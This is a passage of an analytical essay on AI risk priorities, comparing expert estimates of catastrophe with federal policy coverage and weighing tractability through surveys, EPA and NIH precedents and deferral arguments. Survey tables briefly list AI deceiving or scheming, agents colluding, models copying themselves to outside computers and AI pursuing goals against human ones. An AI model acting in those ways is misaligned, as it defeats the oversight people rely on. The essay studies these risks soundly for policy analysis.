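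If competent people with no stake in the outcome studied a risk and concluded that they could do little about it, its neglect is a reason to work on something else, unless circumstances have changed. If nobody appears to have studied it, or those who did would lose money by acting, its neglect is still a reason to work on it, though a weaker one than it first seems. It is therefore worth spending a few days finding out who has considered a risk, and why they stopped, before spending months on a plan to reduce it.

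## How severe the uncovered risks are

The simplest reason to accept a gap in coverage is that the missing risk would do little harm. The severity ratings from Saeri and colleagues can be used to check whether this is true of the risks that Hung and colleagues looked for in federal documents.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) between late 2025 and late 2030 if nobody adds new AI-specific measures.

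One event can belong to several categories, so it would be a mistake to combine these chances as if the risks were independent. For example, an attack with a virus that an AI system helped design could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If eighteen risks with a 10% chance each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe is, and they warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated.

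### The highest-rated risks

The survey ranks risks by mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who puts 20 points on catastrophic harm, 30 on severe, 30 on substantial, 15 on minor and 5 on negligible gives a risk a mean of 3.45. The five highest averages were almost identical:

- Dangerous capabilities (3.49): AI systems acquire abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.
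- Competitive dynamics (3.49): companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.
- Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49): people use AI to build weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm.
- Power centralization (3.47): AI concentrates power and wealth among those who own or control it.
- False information (3.44): AI systems unintentionally spread errors, and people act on them.

The averages are so close partly because each level of the scale adds only one point but covers financial losses roughly a hundred times larger than the level below. A certain loss of $10 billion, the most that counts as severe, is smaller than the expected loss from a 12.8% chance of losing $100 billion. For harms measurable in money, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore a better guide to importance than the mean score. It also separates the five risks more clearly, ranging from 12.8% for false information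 to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

### Severity and federal coverage side by side

The table compares the chance of a catastrophe under business as usual with the federal document counts. Brackets give 95% intervals where the survey's written results include them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts who rated it | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
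| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 | 21 | 1 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 34 | 38 | 2 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 125 | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 | 251 | 41 |
| Governance failure | 14% | 155 | 267 | 107 |
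| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 | 91 | 25 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% or more | 66 | 36 | 7 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 5% or more | 51 | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% or more | 109 | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | no usable estimate | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article about the survey. The "or more" entries are minimums, taken from the experts' ratings for a world with cost-effective mitigation, where no risk fell below 5%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* page has interactive charts of the full distributions, which an analyst should consult before judging any of these risks.

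The experts gave power centralization an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe, yet only 21 of the 684 documents mention it and only one covers it in detail. Competitive dynamics has almost the same severity, with an interval that largely overlaps, but 251 documents mention it and 41 cover it in detail. A difference in severity can't explain why twelve times as many documents mention competitive dynamics.

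Some of the 251 may be mistakes. Federal documents often discuss competition with China, but the scoring rules count only those about the dangers of racing, not those about winning. A language model did the scoring and may not always have told the two apart. Even if half of the 251 were errors, competitive dynamics would still come up about six times as often as power centralization.

Environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals each have about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and each appears in 38 documents. Ten documents cover AI pursuing its own goals in detail, but only two cover environmental harm in detail. The severity rating for environmental harm is less reliable, though, because only 34 experts gave one.

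Of the eight risks with specific figures, federal documents mention governance failure and competitive dynamics most often, but these rank seventh and sixth for the chance of catastrophe. At least within this group, drafters do not seem to give more attention to the risks that experts rate as more severe. However, all eight have a chance of catastrophe above 10%, and the pattern might look different if the comparison included milder risks.

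The argument that a gap exists because the risk is minor therefore looks weak for power centralization and environmental harm. It is harder to judge for multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort. Neither is among the five highest for mean severity, and a minimum of 5% is compatible with a fairly low or a fairly high rank. Still, 5% over five years is high for a supposedly negligible risk.

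### Divergence scores for economic sectors

Hung and colleagues expressed their comparison of sector vulnerability and coverage as scores. They call the difference between the two a divergence, and they intend a large divergence to show where to investigate further.

The calculation starts by converting the experts' median vulnerability rating, from 1 to 5, to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalized vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

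It then measures the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk

The attention divergence is the difference between them:

attention divergence = normalized vulnerability − sector share

For example, the experts rated the finance and insurance sector's vulnerability to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation at 5, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. Of the 160 documents that mention this risk, about 32 (20%) also mention finance. The attention divergence is therefore 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80.

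A second score takes depth into account. Here depth refers only to the documents that mention both the risk and the sector. Hung and colleagues adjust it so that even a brief mention counts for something:

adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth

integrated divergence = normalized vulnerability − √(sector share × adjusted depth)

Across all risks, 36 of the 93 documents that mention finance cover the sector in detail, a depth of 38.7%. If the documents on financial fraud have the same depth, their adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.387 = 0.45. The square root of 0.20 × 0.45 is 0.30, so the integrated divergence is 0.70. The divergence would be 0.86 if none of the documents covered the subject in detail, and 0.55 if they all did.

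Including depth makes the gap look smaller for finance, even though most documents that mention finance treat it only briefly. The square root gives a figure between the sector share and the adjusted depth. Finance's share is lower than its adjusted depth, so including depth raises its coverage figure. For a sector with a share of 0.80 and a depth of 50%, including depth lowers coverage from 0.80 to 0.66 and widens the gap.

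This may help explain why the gaps grew for the information and national security sectors, which many documents mention, when Hung and colleagues included depth. Because the two scores combine different quantities, an analyst should compare sectors within one score and give little weight to a change from one score to the other.

Hung and colleagues give each sector a single score by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Finance has the largest attention score of the 14 sectors. Finance and health care have the two largest integrated scores.

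### Whether the scores measure neglect

The main difficulty is vulnerability, which the survey defined, according to MIT, as a combination of exposure (how much people and operations interact with or depend on AI) and sensitivity (how much harm they would suffer if the danger materialized). Neither depends on how likely the danger is to materialize with existing safeguards in place. A bank that stops nearly all attempted fraud can still be very exposed to attempts and very sensitive to a successful one.

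A sector can therefore have a high vulnerability rating and a low residual risk. This matters especially for finance, because the document collection leaves out most of the extensive regulation that sector already has. The experts' severity ratings under business as usual come closer to residual risk, but they cover each risk as a whole rather than each sector, so the two sets of ratings aren't interchangeable.

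The scores also set an unrealistic standard. The divergence for finance and fraud would be zero only if every document about fraud mentioned finance. But the fraud category also includes plagiarism, blackmail and fake sexual images, and a bill against fake sexual images has little reason to mention finance. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most of the differences are positive by construction, and they do not treat complete coverage as the goal.

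A better baseline might be how often drafters mention a sector in general. Finance comes up in 93 of the 684 documents, or 13.6%, and in 20% of those on fraud. Drafters are thus about one and a half times as likely to mention finance when they deal with fraud as they are overall, which the divergence of 0.80 doesn't show. They may still mention it too rarely.

Squaring the differences also removes their signs. A sector with differences of 0.4 on privacy and 0.4 on fraud gets the same combined score, 0.4, as a sector with 0.4 on privacy and −0.4 on fraud. The first sector gets less attention than its vulnerability suggests on both risks, while the second gets less on privacy and more on fraud. This could affect the score for public administration, which documents mention often although experts rated it as only moderately vulnerable to most risks.

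Squaring also gives extra weight to large divergences. A sector with divergences of 0.8 and 0 has the same average as one with two divergences of 0.4, but its combined score is 0.57 rather than 0.4. That is reasonable if one large divergence is worse than two moderate ones, but that judgment needs justification.

Hung and colleagues checked whether the rankings depended on their choices. Lowering the minimum for depth from 0.1 to 0.05 only swapped the positions of health care and national security. Leaving out AI welfare, which adds to every sector's score because no document mentions it, also changed little. The ranking therefore seems not to depend on small details of the formula, though these checks don't test whether vulnerability is the right thing to compare with coverage.

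The scores are more useful for finding questions than for measuring neglect. An analyst could start with the divergence for a single pair, such as finance and fraud, keep its sign, and find out how much fraud gets past existing controls. A combined score for the whole finance sector is too broad for that because it merges risks that need different remedies.

### How far to trust the severity ratings

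The ratings are opinions, and the intervals around them measure only one source of error. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the experts who answered and recording how much the average changes. A narrow interval means that a similar group of experts would probably have given a similar average. That average could still be wrong, because similar experts could share the same mistake.

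The surveyed experts may overestimate the chance of disaster, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to specialize in its risks and to volunteer for a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues directly invited 826 experts, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They recruited others through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. The experts also rated severity only in their own areas, where they may have been particularly concerned.

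Specialists have previously given higher estimates than forecasters. In a forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%, roughly an eighth of the specialists' figure. Nobody yet knows which group is closer to the truth.

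An error of that size would greatly reduce the absolute chances. For example, dividing the estimate for power centralization by eight lowers it from 18.0% to about 2.3%. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which does not rule out such an error.

A different group of experts rated each risk, and some groups may have been more pessimistic than others. The group that rated environmental harm, for example, may have had little in common with the group that rated lack of transparency. Such differences could affect the ranking, whereas overestimating every risk by the same factor would not change it or the contrast between power centralization and competitive dynamics.

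The experts' choices of their top three concerns are a partial check on this, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks, whatever their specialty. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization, chosen by 23.5%. Power centralization therefore ranks high among the wider panel as well as among the 80 experts who rated its severity. But the wider panel all work on AI risk too, so this check can't correct for any pessimism they share.

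Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field more vivid, or may care about things the severity scale misses. The second explanation is plausible, because overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers mental health or relationships. An analyst who used only the severity ranking might dismiss overreliance as minor for the same kind of reason that makes the AI welfare ratings unusable.

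The scale also gives the same rating to harms of very different severity. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths equal a loss of over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the $100 billion loss that the survey also calls catastrophic. As another example, Saeri and colleagues say that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

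The low financial threshold makes economic risks more likely to qualify. PPC Land quotes an expert who objected that 200 graphic designers losing a year's pay of $50,000 each would count as substantial harm, even if AI made society better off overall. By the same arithmetic, two million people each losing that much would count as a catastrophe. That would be serious, but few people would consider it as bad as an engineered disease that killed a million.

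Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for catastrophic harm at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after experts who tested the survey found it too low, because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage each year. The change left a gap between severe harm, which ends at $10 billion, and catastrophic harm. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

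The survey's 10% threshold deserves similar caution. Saeri and colleagues use it to describe the results and note that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. MIT nevertheless compares it with established safety standards and says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most of them.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. The US Bureau of Reclamation, whose dam safety guidelines Saeri and colleagues cite, sees a stronger case for reducing risk when a dam's annual chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the AI estimates are even roughly right, the risk would be about 25 times that threshold even after an eightfold reduction. But dam engineers can use inspections and records of past failures, while nobody has such records for most AI catastrophes. A worldwide loss of $100 billion, somewhat less than the damage from Hurricane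 Katrina, could also happen in more ways than the failure of one particular dam.

Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents. Saeri and colleagues name power centralization as one of these, so its exact rank is uncertain. But anyone who calls it minor has to explain why specialists in that risk rated it almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, and why the wider panel put it second among its concerns. A general tendency to exaggerate AI risks would not explain either result.

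### When the EPA compared its priorities with its experts' rankings

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar question in the 1980s. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, had about 75 agency managers and specialists compare 31 environmental problems, from hazardous waste sites to damage to the ozone layer. They published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987).

The EPA staff ranked the problems by residual risk, with separate rankings for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as damage to buildings or reduced visibility. They did not combine these into an overall ranking, so they did not have to decide how many cancer cases were as bad as the loss of a wetland.

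The staff's rankings differed a good deal from the agency's priorities. The staff ranked indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into homes), other indoor air pollution, ozone depletion and global warming as fairly high risks, but the agency put little effort into them. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, whose risks the staff ranked as medium or low. Overall, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's rankings.

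A high-ranked problem that got little effort from the EPA wasn't necessarily neglected. Workers' exposure to chemicals was one such problem, but another agency has the main responsibility for safety at work. Some problems may have ranked low because years of spending had brought them under control. Thomas's team also deliberately left out how easily each risk could be reduced, so its rankings of the remaining harm didn't show where more money would do the most good.

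Other experts wanted the government to rely more on such rankings. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the EPA's Science Advisory Board urged the agency to focus on the best opportunities to reduce risk. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, went further in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought public alarm and the reactions of Congress and regulators reinforced one another and led to large spending on small risks. He proposed giving a small group of experienced civil servants the authority to set priorities across agencies.

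Critics doubted that experts' rankings should have so much influence. In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized research on how people judge danger. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first among 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople also considered whether a danger could kill many at once, whether those exposed had any control over it, and whether it threatened future generations.

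These concerns are reasonable, and the number of deaths doesn't settle how much weight they deserve. The legal scholar Donald Hornstein argued in "Reclaiming Environmental Law" (1992) that comparing total risks also neglects fairness. A waste dump that harms a few hundred people may rank low in a national comparison, but those people may be poor, have had no say in where it went, and get none of the profits.

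The public can also be wrong about facts. If people believe that a waste site causes many cancers and it doesn't, their concern is a poor reason to clean it up ahead of a deadlier problem. EPA staff ranked ozone depletion and global warming high when the agency was doing little about either, and that ranking looks sound today. Experts seem better placed to estimate how much harm a problem will cause, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how the public should weigh different kinds of harm.

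The AI survey combines these two tasks. Each expert gave one set of probabilities covering all ten areas of harm, on a scale with preset judgments about which harms were equally bad. The 18.0% for power centralization therefore doesn't show whether experts mainly expected financial losses, violations of rights or the collapse of democratic institutions, so readers who weigh these harms differently can't adjust the figure.

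Following the EPA's method, a future survey could ask experts to rate each kind of harm separately and then ask the public how much weight each should have. It would be good to ask ordinary users and people affected by AI decisions, since the experts considered them the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. Rating each harm separately would take more of the experts' time than the existing survey did, so it would make sense to start with a few risks that look severe but get little coverage, such as power centralization.

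## Whether more effort would reduce the risk

Even work on a severe risk can be a waste if it changes little. How much it changes depends on who does it, what they can spend and how soon they need results. A city government can do almost nothing about the concentration of power among AI developers, while a national competition authority might block a merger. Ten billion dollars might be enough to secure every data center that holds a dangerous model, but ten million won't be.

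Calling a risk "intractable" means little without specifying an actor, a budget and a period. This is easy to forget when using the ITN framework, which expresses tractability as a single number, the share of a risk that a proportional increase in effort would remove. A foundation and a government may need different numbers for the same risk.

### What $10 million would achieve

O'Brien and colleagues fixed the budget and the period in advance. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts how far they agreed with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

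- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in losses.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They encouraged participants to skip areas they didn't know well. The table gives the top six areas and three others that matter here, with the number of raters in brackets.

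| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
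| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 5 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion between agents | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 | 17 |
| Destabilizing dynamics among many agents | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 | 18 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |

Most of the top scores are based on ratings from three or four people. If one of the three who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth place. The scores for monitoring agents and for detecting hidden capabilities are more reliable because more people gave them and largely agreed. The two-year period the raters considered is also nearly over, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that such results become outdated quickly.

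Every area of research on interactions between AI agents finished in the top 30, with measurement and testing seventh and security eighth. Collusion and destabilizing dynamics closely match what the MIT catalogue calls multi-agent risks, which only nine federal documents mention. There are few rules, perhaps because the subject is new, as Hung and colleagues suggested, but the experts who ranked these areas thought a modest research budget would bring progress.

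People who chose to rate multi-agent research probably work on it and may be too hopeful about it. But computer security specialists could be biased in the same way, and they rated several of their own areas as hard to advance with $10 million. Enthusiasm for one's own field therefore can't fully explain the high multi-agent scores.

The summary of the survey counts eight areas as highly important but not tractable at this scale, although the full results list nine. Six of the nine concern security:

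- controlling access to models
- securing the supply chain for hardware and software
- protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their encryption keys
- running models in isolated hardware
- detecting tampering with models or their training data
- preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers

The other three are understanding how language models reason, getting models to reveal what they know, and using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones.

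O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programs that run for several years, and point out that governments can pay for them. Only two areas scored higher than access control for importance, yet it came 44th overall because its raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. This ranking is useful to a small foundation, but a government that could spend a hundred times as much would be wrong to conclude from it that access control should wait.

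The importance ratings also hold only if somebody uses the research. Nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring dangers. A test that reveals a dangerous capability prevents harm only if somebody then holds the model back or adds a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so nobody rated the rules that might make companies act on such tests.

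The scores are for 105 areas, not for the risks themselves. Better monitoring of agents might reduce several of the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue, while environmental harm may depend much more on power plants and cooling water than on any of the listed areas. To use these scores, an analyst has to work out which areas are relevant to a given risk and whether progress in them would be enough.

Some risks have no usable scores. The list included methods for reducing the concentration of power, the most conspicuous gap in the severity comparison. O'Brien and colleagues left that area out of the ranking because at most two people rated its importance or tractability. They dropped 29 areas for this reason, including all those on fairness, privacy and ethics. Of the 43 participants who described their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science. The missing scores therefore reflect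 who took part, and an analyst shouldn't treat them as low scores.

### Catastrophe estimates under pragmatic mitigations

The Delphi survey does have figures for power centralization. The table compares the business-as-usual estimates from Saeri and colleagues with those for "pragmatic mitigations", the scenario in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The last column is calculated as follows:

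relative fall = (estimate before − estimate after) ÷ estimate before

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
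| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |

The second column of estimates contains only whole numbers, so small differences mean little. Because of rounding, the relative fall could be anywhere from 36% to 42% for power centralization and from 42% to 47% for dangerous capabilities. Only competitive dynamics and environmental harm clearly differ from the rest.

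Saeri and colleagues advise against reading the last column as a ranking by tractability, because they can't tell why the estimates fell furthest for risks that started high. Experts may have thought that those risks respond better to mitigation, or they may have been counting measures already under way. The larger drops may also only reflect the higher starting estimates. If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, a risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe would fall by nine percentage points and a risk with a 10% chance would fall by four and a half, even though both were equally easy to reduce.

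Measuring each fall as a share of the starting estimate corrects for that last effect, at least in its simplest form. The estimates for competitive dynamics and environmental harm started at almost the same level, yet the one for competitive dynamics fell by nearly twice as many points, so starting levels can't explain the difference. But a different group of experts rated each risk, and the two groups may have had different policies in mind.

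The scenario also set no budget, and measures that are cost-effective against two risks can still cost far more for one than for the other. Suppose the measures experts had in mind would cost $5 billion for competitive dynamics and $1 billion for power centralization. Each billion would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points for competitive dynamics and seven for power centralization, reversing their order in the table. These figures would still be averages for a whole package of measures, whereas a funder wants to know how much the next billion would reduce the risk.

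Since their study did not measure tractability, Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate survey on how effective and feasible particular mitigations are.

Still, the results are some evidence that more effort would help. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The narrow range is a reason for caution, because it could mean that many experts lowered every estimate by a similar amount without thinking about specific remedies.

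One expert called power centralization perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and doubted that technical measures alone could reverse this. Saeri and colleagues conclude that such problems belong more to competition policy, labor protection and similar fields than to developers' safety teams. So even if the head of a safety team could fairly call power centralization intractable, a competition authority would have little basis for saying so before it had tried to reduce the risk.

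### The argument over medical research funding

American medical researchers and their critics have argued about a similar claim for decades. In the 1990s, some members of Congress complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, did not spend in proportion to how many people each disease affected or what it cost. Patients' groups also complained that NIH was neglecting their diseases.

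NIH answered in a 1997 booklet that need was one of several criteria. Another was scientific opportunity: "Not all problems are equally approachable, no matter their importance to public health." NIH argued that spending more on a disease was wasteful if researchers had no promising leads or if there were too few researchers to fund.

In the National Academies' *Criteria for Priority Setting* (1998), a committee of the Institute of Medicine accepted NIH's criteria for setting priorities as reasonable but found that NIH did not explain how it combined them in practice. The committee wanted NIH to show that it had systematically considered the burden of each disease, along with scientific opportunity and what other funders were doing, but it didn't expect spending to match need.

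A year later, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH's spending on 29 diseases with several measures of the harm they did. Spending rose with the burden of disease. But by every measure, research on AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia was generously funded, while research on peptic ulcers and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that smoking often causes, got relatively little. The best predictor of funding was the number of healthy years lost to disability and early death, which explained 39% of the variation.

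*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with 2006 spending, and the figure was 33%. In its data, NIH spent about $5,000 on AIDS research for each healthy year North Americans lost to AIDS, and about $40 on COPD research for each healthy year they lost to COPD.

Scientific opportunity could justify part of that difference. The economist Frank Lichtenberg points out that the burden of a disease is only the potential benefit of research. Gillum and colleagues mention earlier successes against infectious diseases and the danger that AIDS would spread as possible reasons to spend heavily on it. They also note that funders may see less need for new research where proven remedies exist, as with smoking.

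But they looked for signs of opportunity by adding counts of patents and of articles in leading journals to their model, and neither helped to predict a disease's funding. The amount that charities raised for the disease did help, which suggests that advocacy mattered. This doesn't refute NIH's defence, because patents and articles are crude measures that reflect past research that earlier grants paid for. But it was the only test anyone in this exchange tried, and it didn't support the defence.

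The pattern also barely changed. Most diseases that got less funding than their burden predicted in 1996 still did in 2006. If funding followed opportunity, we would expect it to shift more over ten years, as discoveries opened up some fields and researchers ran out of ideas in others. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021) lists another possible explanation, that each disease gets an increase based on its funding in earlier years.

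*New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* (Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl, 2013) used a newer database covering 107 diseases and found that funding did follow deaths and hospitalizations, contrary to findings that NIH is unresponsive. The dispute is partly about which measure of burden to use. Gross and colleagues had already warned that different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same disease.

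A funder can reasonably cite a lack of opportunity when it can name what is missing, such as a lead, an instrument or a skill, and when its spending changes once somebody supplies it. The argument becomes an excuse for habit when the funder could have paid for what is missing. Researchers go where the grants are, so a shortage of qualified people may result from earlier neglect. NIH's own criteria allow for this by including training new scientists and spreading some money across every area of health, because nobody can predict where discoveries will come from.

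A research agency that ignores collusion between AI agents for lack of specialists could likewise fund a few doctorates and see what the research produces. The ratings that O'Brien and colleagues collected would make it hard to argue that there are no promising leads. An agency that has never asked anyone about the concentration of power has no basis yet for claiming that work on it offers little chance of progress.

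### Waiting for better tools

Even a tractable problem may be better left for later, because evidence accumulates, tools improve, and AI systems may soon do much of the work that now needs scarce specialists. Suppose a study of some AI risk would cost $10 million today but $2 million in three years, and that its results would prevent $2 million of harm a year. Waiting saves $8 million and allows $6 million of harm, so it is worthwhile. If the results would prevent $4 million of harm a year, waiting allows $12 million of harm and is a mistake.

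William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a much bolder version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and make a century of progress in perhaps a decade, is more likely than not this century. A sceptic might then say that the only problem worth working on now is making sure that superintelligent AI does what people intend. On this view, nothing else matters if that fails, because the AI takes over, and if it succeeds the AI can solve everything else.

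MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, investing more today in searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value. They would also mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences, which they expect to arrive late, though they want a few people to develop expertise in both.

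Under their test, a challenge is a poor candidate for deferral if it will arise before AI can help with it, or if some opportunity to deal with it will close before then. They also make an exception to deferral for work that makes useful AI help available sooner or gets decision-makers to use it.

The concentration of power meets neither condition. A small group might take control of a country or a company using AI well short of superintelligence. More advanced AI couldn't then restore the balance, because that group would control it. The chance to prevent such a takeover by agreement also may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clear who stands to gain power from AI, those people will have reason to resist restrictions.

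The same logic applies between countries. Two rivals that don't know which of them will win a race might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. But once one has won, it has no incentive to share.

Opportunities can also close for more ordinary reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate and can then last for decades; the Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years. Early decisions about the internet's protocols and laws still shape it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that very little thought has gone into the equivalent protocols and laws for AI agents, such as who is liable for the harm they do or how to trace an action to a particular agent. Some multi-agent risks may therefore be much easier to reduce now than after companies have built their products around whatever rules exist.

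They also put the welfare of AI systems among the issues where some opportunities may close early, since early decisions could have lasting effects. They mostly recommend research into which protections would be desirable, because almost nobody has tried to work that out. It would be too early to call the absence of federal rules on AI welfare a missed chance to legislate, but that is no reason to put off the research.

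In the example of the $10 million study, waiting can become the worse choice if the results might come too late to influence a decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments sign a treaty within the three years, and that having the results in time would improve the treaty enough to prevent another $30 million of harm. Waiting then has an expected cost of $9 million (the earlier $6 million plus 10% of $30 million), which is more than the $8 million it saves.

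The test by MacAskill and Moorhouse depends on guesses about the order in which technologies will arrive. Someone who expects slower progress will count less on future AI help and so see less reason to defer work, but will also expect the opportunities to act to last longer. People who disagree about the timing can still use the test to identify which forecasts they dispute.

### Severe risks with no known remedy

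If a risk is severe and nobody knows how to make the technology safe, there is reason to doubt the value of more safety research on it, at least for now, but not to act as if the risk were small. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can effectively mitigate might call for restricting the use of AI, pausing development of the most advanced systems, or preparing society for the harm.

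Restriction works even when nobody understands the danger well enough to remove it. For example, a company that can't yet protect its model weights could choose not to build a model that would be disastrous if stolen. OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 was a small step of this kind.

A restriction can also be temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for the time being, so that people have longer to decide, with AI advice, how to govern such settlement. This would postpone the danger as well as the work of preparing for it. Anyone who argues for waiting should say whether they mean to postpone both or only the work, because postponing only the work leaves people exposed to the danger in the meantime.

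Restrictions have drawbacks. A pause delays useful products along with dangerous ones, and if only one country pauses, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead. If those drawbacks are too serious, preparing for the harm may still be worthwhile. A government that can't prevent AI from displacing workers can extend unemployment insurance, and one that can't rule out an engineered epidemic can stockpile protective equipment.

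Intractability justifies leaving a severe risk alone only if technical research is stuck, restriction would do more harm than good, and preparation would help little. For the concentration of power, preparation looks like the weakest of these options, since the people harmed would have lost much of their ability to change things afterwards. This strengthens the case for early limits, even if nobody yet knows exactly which limits would work.

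## Whether general laws and safeguards already handle the risk

A severe risk may need no new rules if general laws and safeguards already keep it small. We can't tell from the federal document counts whether they do, because the AGORA archive leaves out most law that doesn't mention AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives securities regulation, civil rights law and tort law (the rules on when people must pay for harm they cause) as examples of what it excludes. It leaves them out because the list of older laws that could affect AI might be endless, and people would disagree about what belongs on it.

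The archive omits old laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but it does include documents that apply them to AI, so it would include an agency's guidance on how the act applies to racially discriminatory AI. The count therefore leaves out regulators that enforce their existing rules without writing about AI. Hung and colleagues raise this problem for finance and health care, which are both heavily regulated, but add that AI could still bring problems that general rules miss, such as decisions nobody can explain.

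Hung and colleagues also suggest that people who draft AI documents may hold back to avoid duplicating existing rules. This could explain a gap in a sector such as finance, but it is a poor explanation for the risks that hardly anyone mentions. If it were the main reason for low counts, the risks with the most established law should appear in the fewest documents, and the opposite seems closer to the truth. Privacy has long had its own laws, and 184 federal documents mention it as an AI risk. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare have no comparable body of law. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, and none mention AI welfare. Drafters may find it easier to write about AI where they have an older rule to copy.

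### Why governments rely on general mechanisms

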